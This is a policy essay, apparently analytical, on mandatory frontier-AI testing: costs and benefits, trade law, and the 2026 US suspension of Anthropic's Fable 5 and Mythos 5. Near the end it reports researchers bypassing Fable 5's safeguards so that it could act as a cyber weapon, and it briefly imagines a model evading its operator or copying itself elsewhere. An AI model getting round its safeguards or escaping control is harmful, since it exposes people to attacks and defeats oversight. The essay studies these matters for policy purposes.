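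But a threshold doesn't help a company that is growing into a serious rival to the leaders, so this part of the objection still holds. The company takes on the full set of duties just as it starts to compete with firms that have had compliance departments for years. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows, though some capable models would get less scrutiny in the meantime.

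### Rules that fit later systems badly

AI changes faster than legislation, which is why AEI prefers transparency to detailed rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that even with unlimited money, human experts could not check future systems quickly enough, so software will have to do much of the checking. Tomkowitz adds, on the Chamber's behalf, that businesses can't work out what a law will cost them if it refers to standards that nobody has written yet.

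Lawmakers can't fully satisfy all these critics. Companies want officials to settle the standards before enforcing them, but settled standards are the most likely to go out of date. A reasonable compromise is to put the duty to test and the deadline for reviews in the law, and let a technical body update the tests with some notice. Developers would then know how long a review could take, even if they didn't know exactly what testers would look for.

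*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines regulation that would tighten in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, developers might have to submit a structured case that a run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually, they might need regulators' approval before starting particular runs.

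This makes the burden grow with the danger, which answers part of the objection. But each stage increases control. A regulator that gains powers when models look dangerous may be reluctant to give them up if the models turn out to be safe, so it would be sensible for the later stages to expire unless legislators renew them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats the slowness of politics as a reason for urgency. If a law takes years to pass, legislators who wait until they know exactly what to write may well finish too late. The objection about bad fit is a good reason not to list particular tests in a statute, but a much weaker reason to oppose a simple duty to give testers access.

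### Whether a slower country loses the race

David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei supports binding rules but shares some of this concern. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

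Nuclear power shows how such a lead can disappear. In *TESTIMONY* to the US House of Representatives, Ted Nordhaus said that two new plants in Georgia had the first new reactor designs to reach commercial operation in the nearly 50-year history of the US nuclear regulator. They were a decade late and billions of dollars over budget. China, meanwhile, had more than 20 reactors under construction. Nordhaus campaigns for nuclear power, and his comparison doesn't separate the effect of licensing from the effects of construction problems or cheap gas. A 30-day review is also very different from nuclear licensing. Still, his example is a fair warning about what can happen when a state must approve each design and has no deadline.

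ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the race argument in more detail. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months. The leading US companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that China makes up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

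If Chinese companies make progress by learning from American models, delaying American releases also slows China. If US companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap between them might hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, it could even widen.

The evidence behind these estimates is thin, and delaying releases wouldn't stop Chinese developers from benefiting from published research and stolen secrets. American companies are also trying to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If those safeguards hold, release delays would do less to slow China, but China would fall further behind anyway, so waiting would be less risky for the US.

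If China gained a full month from a 30-day review, with or without distillation, a seven-month US lead would shrink by about a seventh, and the loss would not grow with each new model. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the lead more. ChinaTalk expects them to use up a considerable part of it, though probably not all.

The race argument is therefore a serious objection to long halts but a weak one to a month of testing. Export controls may well affect the outcome of the race more than either a halt or testing would. Business Standard reported that the US moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several countries days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen. This protects the computing advantage that most of the American lead seems to depend on.

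### Developers who ask for binding rules

Some of the companies that a mandate would cover have asked for one. In June Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that Trump's executive order should go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson later called the contents of the company's draft bill "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

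OpenAI is less specific. In its November post, it calls for shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but Webtekno points out that it doesn't propose a way to enforce them. That omission is considerable, because a standard that Google could ignore would not have helped OpenAI when it paused. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, when OpenAI's pause may still have been in force.

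*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss developers' warnings as overblown or self-serving. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI's support for testing is still good evidence that it wouldn't cripple the largest developers. Their support provides very little evidence about whether testing would be fair to everyone else.

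### When a mandate pays for itself

A rough calculation shows how the costs and benefits fit together. For each release, a mandate is worth having if

p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × f × B

where

- p is the chance that the release would lead to disaster;
- r is the share of such disasters that testing would prevent;
- L is the loss from a disaster;
- C is the cost of the delay;
- f is the rate of false alarms, in which testing blocks a harmless model;
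- B is the cost of one false alarm.

The left side is the expected loss that testing prevents. The right side is the cost of testing, including the loss from harmless models it stops by mistake. Solving for p gives the break-even chance, (C + f × B) ÷ (r × L + f × B).

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and testing would prevent a fifth of such disasters. Testing delays each release, at a cost of $500 million, and blocks one harmless model in a hundred, at a cost of $20 billion each time. These false alarms add an average of $200 million per release, so the total cost is about $700 million. The mandate's expected benefit exceeds that cost if more than about 0.35 per cent of releases, or one in 286, would cause a disaster without testing.

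If testing prevents only 2 per cent of disasters, p has to exceed about 3.5 per cent.

| Disasters prevented (r) | False alarms (f) | Break-even chance per release (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 11% |

With ten releases a year, a 0.35 per cent chance of disaster per release means about a 3 per cent chance of at least one disaster that year, while a 3.5 per cent chance per release means about 30 per cent. Someone who believed the higher figure would want to slow or stop development rather than settle for tests that miss 98 per cent of disasters. Weak tests are therefore hard to justify on either view of the danger, unless they add very little expense or delay.

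The value of r should include only disasters that voluntary testing would miss. It also depends on whether anyone acts on the test results. If tests found 40 per cent of dangerous models and developers held back half of those, r would be 20 per cent. How much tests can detect is a separate question, but r depends heavily on the answer.

A power to block models makes it more likely that someone acts, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If officials could only advise, a false alarm would do little harm, because the developer could release the model anyway. With no false alarms at all, the break-even chance falls from 0.35 to 0.25 per cent, but only on the generous assumption that developers would follow advice as often as they would obey an order.

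A large enough loss can dominate the formula's result. If a disaster killed seven million people and each death were valued at $10 million, the loss, L, would be $70 trillion. Even tests that prevented only 2 per cent of disasters would then be worth their cost if the chance of a disaster, p, were above 0.05 per cent. This is a reason to be careful with the formula, and the argument from a five per cent chance has the same weakness.

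Legislators have more influence over the cost of delay. If testers worked while the developer was still using the model internally, C might fall from $500 million to $100 million. With r at 2 per cent and f at 1 per cent, the break-even chance would drop from 3.5 to about 1.5 per cent. False alarms would then cost twice as much as the delay, and making the tests more accurate would save more than making them faster.

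## The objection that testing rules close markets

Most countries buy their frontier models from abroad, so a rule that requires testing before sale is also a rule about imports. Critics make three separate complaints about its effect on trade:

- Developers may delay or withhold products where the rules are strict.
- If every country sets its own test, exporters pay for much the same work many times.
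- A state may use a safety test to favour its own companies.

### Products that arrive late or not at all

Technology companies often blame European law for late launches. According to Euronews (2026), they cite the AI Act, data protection rules or the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their rivals. The best-known cases are a few years old. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was missing from the EU and UK, and listed earlier delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

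| Product | Reason for the delay | When it reached the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Concerns at the Irish data protection regulator | July 2023, about four months after the US |
| Meta's AI assistant | A dispute with the same regulator over training on users' posts | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | The Digital Markets Act | Spring 2025, about five months after the US |
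| OpenAI's Sora | European regulation, according to Fortune | February 2025, less than three months after the US |

The companies said they were being prudent. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected them of slowing launches to make a political point.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, 11 per cent were released late or not at all in the EU, and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation. It judged causes from public sources, which presumably include the companies' own explanations, so the true number may be lower.

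Data protection law caused most of the delays, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. However, the study's data end before August 2026, when the EU could first enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers.

The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, companies were reacting partly to uncertainty. A testing rule with a published standard and a firm deadline should cause fewer delays than a vague one, even if the vague one is more lenient.

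Few of the delays involved the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European software developers could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market. Europeans did lose access to Anthropic's best models in June, but the cause was US export controls. South Korea's AI policy chief has warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

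### Many countries, many tests

CSIS found that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and on what their AI laws should cover. For example, South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is ten times the EU's, and South Korea adds other criteria. A developer may therefore have to assess a model for one market and not for another.

The complaint about duplicate tests is mostly about delay. Suppose ten countries each required a separate test that cost the developer $2 million and took 30 days. The $20 million total would be small for a company that spends far more on training. The developer would wait 30 days if the tests ran at the same time, but 300 days if they ran one after another, which is far longer than a leading model usually stays ahead.

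Industry estimates of the cost are much higher. ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, told the US government that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost, or would probably cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year. But those laws cover far more than frontier model testing, so the figure is weak evidence of what a narrow mandate would cost.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has drawn many of the same complaints. CCIA (2025), a trade body for US technology companies, objected to the draft rules on transparency, impact assessments and which systems count as "high-impact". BSA (2025), which represents software companies, urged the Korean government to suspend the obligations on businesses. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank, argued that the Act's definitions were broad enough to cover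 ordinary tools and that its reporting duties concerned process more than performance. The ministry in charge can take up to 60 days to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, expects this to delay some launches.

So far the Act looks more like an inconvenience than a barrier to the market. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, calls it "flexible". Korean officials are putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine for failing to label AI content is only about $20,000. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min thought the draft rules made the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Korean companies weren't ready for it either. Mok cites a survey of 101 local AI start-ups in which 98 per cent had no system for complying.

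### Tests that favour home firms

Officials can enforce a neutrally worded rule more harshly against some firms than others. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) found that Korea's competition authority fined US firms on average 21 times as much as Korean firms between 2016 and 2025. Excluding cases about abuse of a dominant position, the ratio was three to one. Large firms tend to get large fines, so these averages don't prove bias, but they help explain why American companies distrust rules that look neutral.

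Some governments also say they want to depend less on foreign AI. The law firm King & Spalding points to a European Commission report that treats reliance on non-EU AI as a threat to democratic governance. A foreign developer that failed a test run by such a government might wonder whether it failed because its system was unsafe or because it was foreign.

None of this shows that a state has failed a foreign frontier model in testing to protect a domestic one. The main American accusation of AI protectionism in 2026 concerned government purchasing. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) added a section on South Korea to its yearly report on trade barriers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. USTR complained that Korea had shut American companies out of contracts for AI chips and cloud computing. The Korean newspaper Financial News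 (2026) replied that USTR was ignoring South Korea's security circumstances.

### American pressure on foreign rules

In December 2025 USTR accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies, and threatened to retaliate. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) urged USTR to do so. Section 301, part of a US trade law, lets the government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unreasonable. CCIA (2026) also added restrictive AI regulations to its yearly list of complaints to USTR.

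The American position changes with the administration. Under President Biden, USTR dropped or cut back its earlier complaints about several foreign laws, including the AI Act, to the dismay of CCIA (2024). Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* calls USTR's yearly report "a value judgment" and notes that it has long gone beyond policies that explicitly discriminate. Not every entry should therefore be treated as proof of protectionism.

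The pressure seems to have had some effect. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) reported in January that the EU was pausing some of its restrictions under pressure from the Trump administration. In July the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. But it kept its rules for frontier models, which it has been able to enforce since August.

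Tariffs could make a dispute over AI very expensive. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including rates of up to 15 per cent for the EU and South Korea. Those rates could rise to 20 and 25 per cent if USTR judged the EU's and South Korea's commitments unsatisfactory, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. The tariffs are a response to excess manufacturing capacity, not AI, but a government considering a testing mandate has to allow for similar tariffs in response. For a country that sold $100 billion of goods a year to the US, each extra five percentage points would add $5 billion in tariffs if trade stayed the same, far more than the tests would cost.

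### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) law has different rules for goods and services, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods. Article 2.1 requires a country to treat imports no worse than similar products made at home or in other countries. Under Article 2.2, a technical rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of what could happen if the aim were not met. The aims it lists include national security and human safety. Article 5 applies a similar standard to testing, which must be no stricter than needed to give adequate confidence that a product complies.

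To decide whether a rule is necessary, WTO judges look at how much it contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade and how serious it would be if the aim were not achieved. They then usually ask whether the country could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure that worked as well.

A rule can discriminate without mentioning nationality, as a case about cigarettes shows. The US banned flavoured cigarettes in 2009 but exempted menthol. Most of the banned clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. The US lost the case in 2012 because it could not justify the distinction on health grounds.

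Customers mostly use frontier models over the internet, on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. This makes the models a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services would probably apply instead. A country must normally give all foreign suppliers the same treatment, so it couldn't test American models and exempt French ones. But it has to treat foreign suppliers as favourably as its own only in the sectors it has agreed to open. Governments drew up most of their lists of open sectors in the 1990s, so it is debatable where a frontier model belongs. "Computer services" seems the best fit, and the UK and EU have largely opened that sector.

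The services agreement has no direct equivalent of Article 2.2, but it allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order or human life. Judges again ask whether there are alternatives and whether the measure discriminates.

Both goods and services rules also have security exceptions. In an emergency in international relations, a country may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Russia relied on the exception for goods after it restricted Ukrainian freight crossing its territory. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel rejected the view that a country alone decides when the exception applies. Its reasoning had three steps:

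1. The panel checks for itself whether there is a war or other emergency in international relations.
2. The country may define its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith.
3. The measure must have a plausible connection with those interests.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly such an emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected the same defence for US tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency. The US refused to accept the rulings.

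A government that cites a general fear of losing control of AI would probably fail at step 1, since that fear isn't a crisis between states. It would do better to argue that its test is necessary for safety.

WTO law is also hard to enforce. The WTO's appeals court has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can often block the ruling by appealing. Even before then, winning a case sometimes achieved little. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, but the US never fully complied.

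### Testing the law on an invented rule

Imagine a country with this rule: nobody may sell a frontier model here until it passes a state test. If an exporting country complained, a WTO panel would probably ask:

1. **Is the model a good or a service?** A model that customers use online is probably a service. An open-weight model that people download is harder to classify.
2. **Does the rule discriminate?** It covers every frontier model, so it looks neutral. But if the government set the threshold just above the size of its national champion's models, the case would start to resemble the one about cigarettes.
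3. **Is the aim legitimate?** Protecting people from a system its operator can't control would almost certainly qualify.
4. **Is the test necessary?** The government would have to show that the test helps to prevent the danger, which depends on what tests can detect. The exporting country might propose that the government accept tests already done abroad. A government with no good answer to that would probably lose.

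Some versions of the rule would be much easier to defend than others.

| Design choice | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All models with comparable abilities, wherever developers built them | A threshold that happens to spare domestic firms |
| Standard | An international standard, or a published national one | A secret national standard |
| Timing | A fixed deadline, after which sales may begin | No deadline |
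| Tests done abroad | Officials accept sound results | Officials repeat every test |
| After a failure | Reasons, a chance to fix the model and an appeal | A ban without explanation |

If a published standard includes the test questions, developers can train a model to do well on them. Some tests about weapons also have to stay classified. The government could publish the abilities it tests and the result it requires but keep the questions secret, as school examiners do.

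### Shared standards and test results

Supporters of mandates reply that well-designed rules avoid most of the trade problem. A rule that applies equally to every developer is harder to use against foreign ones. Officials can still enforce it unfairly, but independent evaluators and a right of appeal would make that more difficult.

Shared standards would reduce duplicate work, and mutual recognition could reduce it further. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts the other's test results. Their rules can differ, because a laboratory in one country can test products against the other's requirements. The UK and US have such an agreement for telecoms equipment. In the example with ten countries, the developer would pay for one test instead of ten, provided it covered all ten countries' requirements.

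Accepting another country's test results is harder for frontier models than for telecoms equipment. There is no settled standard for a safe model, so a country has to trust the other's judgement. Some American results are classified, and other countries can't rely on results they aren't allowed to see. A developer might also choose the most lenient institute. To prevent this, countries could recognise only institutes whose methods they have inspected, and keep the right to test a model again. ITPro reports that Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help build trust.

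Demand for shared test results will probably grow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that many governments, before they allow a model to be deployed, will want confidence that its developer has tested it properly. Most of those governments couldn't afford an institute like AISI.

### Whether Britain could make testing a condition of sale

Some supporters of mandates see the effect on market access as an advantage, because it gives a government power over companies based elsewhere. Stuart Harvey, who runs a British data company, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency about training data "a condition of operating here". The same approach could apply to testing.

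Narayan, the AI minister, has been cool towards legislation, saying in the autumn that Britain lacks the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. The lack of infrastructure is a reason not to regulate the building of superintelligence in Britain, but it has little to do with sales. A country with customers can impose a condition of sale even if it has no developers. Having no frontier developer of its own to protect would even make Britain's motives easier to believe.

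Whether companies would obey depends on how much they would lose by refusing. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in Britain and would lose 10 per cent of that, or $200 million, if it sold only older models there. It releases four models a year, and each needs a test that costs $10 million and takes 30 days.

| Developer's choice | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Test every model | About $106 million ($40 million for tests and $66 million in lost sales while waiting) |
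| Sell only older models in Britain | $200 million |
| Leave Britain | $2 billion |

On these invented figures the developer complies, but refusing would lose it much less than the whole British market, because it could keep most of its British income by selling only older models. If each test cost more than about $33 million, that would be the better choice. A 90-day review would have much the same effect, since British customers would then spend almost the whole year waiting. The developer might also refuse a cheap test if it expected many other countries to copy the rule.

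Countries with less buying power than the EU have blocked AI products before. In early 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned an image-generating assistant that people had used to make sexualised deepfakes, according to Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026). European authorities were investigating the same product, so it is hard to tell how much the bans alone influenced the company. Britain too would have more leverage if it acted with others. If it accepted the evaluations developers already carry out for the EU, complying would cost them very little extra.

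Even the EU doesn't get full compliance. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. A company with no offices or large customers in a country has little to lose by ignoring its rules, and if the company publishes a model's parameters, people there can still download them.

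Britain could probably get the large American developers to accept a short, inexpensive test, as long as the US government didn't object. Britain was not among the economies in USTR's November tariff proposals, and ministers would want to avoid being added. But making the test a condition of sale would give AISI no right to test a model that the developer doesn't sell in Britain, so the rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1 in September.

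## The objection to putting security agencies in charge

Someone has to decide when to use a rule that can keep a model off the market. If loss of control threatens national security, defence and intelligence officials are the obvious candidates. Critics worry that a government could use this power against companies it dislikes, and that secrecy would prevent anyone from proving it. Deciding who may use the most capable models also makes a state much more powerful.

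Much of this was speculation until June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for nearly three weeks.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the general danger in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Under their theory of securitisation, an issue becomes a security matter when a leader persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value, such as the state. The leader can then take measures that normal politics wouldn't allow, including secret ones. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to deal with problems through ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

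Burnham's warning of a "dangerous tipping point" looks like an attempt at securitisation, but he responded through ordinary politics, with a cabinet committee, a request for transparency and a plan for a G20 agreement. In the US, by contrast, Trump plays down the dangers of AI, yet his administration used exceptional powers against an AI company.

Buzan and his colleagues argue that in cases like this, the state has dealt with one kind of threat for so long that it has built permanent laws and agencies for it, and officials no longer have to persuade anyone before they act. Export control is such a system. Existing security law may therefore be a better guide than alarming speeches to where exceptional measures will come from.

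### Three criticisms of state control

Narayanan and Kapoor object to what they call nonproliferation, in which states limit who may hold a technology, as they do with nuclear weapons. For AI, this means licensing, export controls and restrictions on open-weight models. They expect such limits to fail eventually because knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. In the meantime, a few companies would supply everyone, so a single flaw could affect thousands of products. They would rather make society resilient. For example, a hospital that fixes its software quickly is safer from any AI model used for hacking, including stolen and foreign ones.

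Resilience is the better answer when many people could use many different models for hacking. It is less convincing if a system could do serious damage before anyone had time to repair anything. Resilience can also be combined with restricting access. Early access for trusted partners under Trump's June order builds resilience, but it requires temporarily withholding the model from everyone else.

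Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, distrusts powers that let officials tell companies directly what they may build or release. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do. This would keep politicians away from decisions about individual models. But certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and they could do little about a developer that never volunteered.

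When Kyle renamed AISI in 2025, British critics objected instead to its scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the decision to leave bias out of its work. An unfair system for deciding benefit claims can hurt many people without threatening the state, so a security institute has little reason to look for it. The criticism is fair, though regulators can deal with bias. There is less evidence that the new name brought secrecy or exceptional powers. AISI still publishes research and can't order a company to do anything.

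### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

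The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that they were offline by midnight. Customers in Britain lost access too, and Narayan, the UK's AI minister, treated this as a question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

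Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this licence requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect immediately.

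Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models, but *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026) notes that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks described a bypass that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

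In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company thought that recalling models for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

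On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and it returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

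Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because four weeks earlier the June order had ruled out using its framework to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

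The order's legal weak point was that Fable 5 never left Anthropic's computers. Users sent it requests and received answers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

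The department could argue that access gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this doubtful. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the US a program's machine-readable code isn't an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein, however, thinks the legal framework was at least plausible.

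A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the last controls on Fable 5 a week later, which left little time for a court to settle the question.

### The Pentagon's ban

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. It had a $200 million contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On 27 February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they were cutting the company off, and on 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. The measures required all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, according to the U.S.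 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The designations rested on two laws, and courts reached opposite conclusions about the designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside and called the government's record "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" the product, and that the law does not require a bad motive.

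That reasoning could discourage the restraint that keeps people in control. Seventeen former security officials warned the court in October that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also called the process a sham, because Hegseth announced the decision four days before he made the formal finding. The case is unfinished, as Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear it. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

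The Pentagon has a reasonable argument too. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Most people would want an elected government rather than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But the Pentagon could have acted on that argument by buying from someone else, without stopping contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

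The ban and the June order came from different departments, under different laws and for nearly opposite reasons. The Pentagon thought Claude had too many restrictions, while the Commerce Department thought Fable 5's were too easy to bypass. Still, Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to ban Anthropic. Early that month, he had also refused the company's request to change its designation.

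### Speed and arbitrariness

The June order shows that the US government can get a model switched off quickly. Anthropic took both models offline within about six and a half hours of receiving the letter. This was possible partly because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The models also ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and the company obeyed. Fast approval and a cooperative company would not help much with a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

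The order was also badly designed for stopping a dangerous model. It restricted access by nationality, so Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5. That restriction makes some sense against foreign spies, but a system that evades its operator's control is just as dangerous when an American uses it. Rozenshtein adds that banning Anthropic's foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

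It is harder to judge whether the government acted arbitrarily. There was a real report of a bypass, and officials lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with it. OpenAI was also affected, and at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The way the dispute ended is not very reassuring either, because the outcome of a safety decision shouldn't depend on who takes part in the talks. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, whose relations with the administration were poor, stayed out of them, and that this helped to reduce friction.

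The public facts fit both an honest overreaction and a grudge. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, asked Lutnick twelve questions that could have helped show which it was. The questions included what evidence he had, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Even a fair decision would look suspicious if these questions went unanswered.

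Some of the arbitrariness comes from the lack of a general law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that a government unwilling to write broader safety rules may be left with only private, one-off orders. Opponents of regulation may therefore get a more intrusive state than a statute would have created. Kessler told Congress he didn't think more regulation meant more national security, but he warned developers that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

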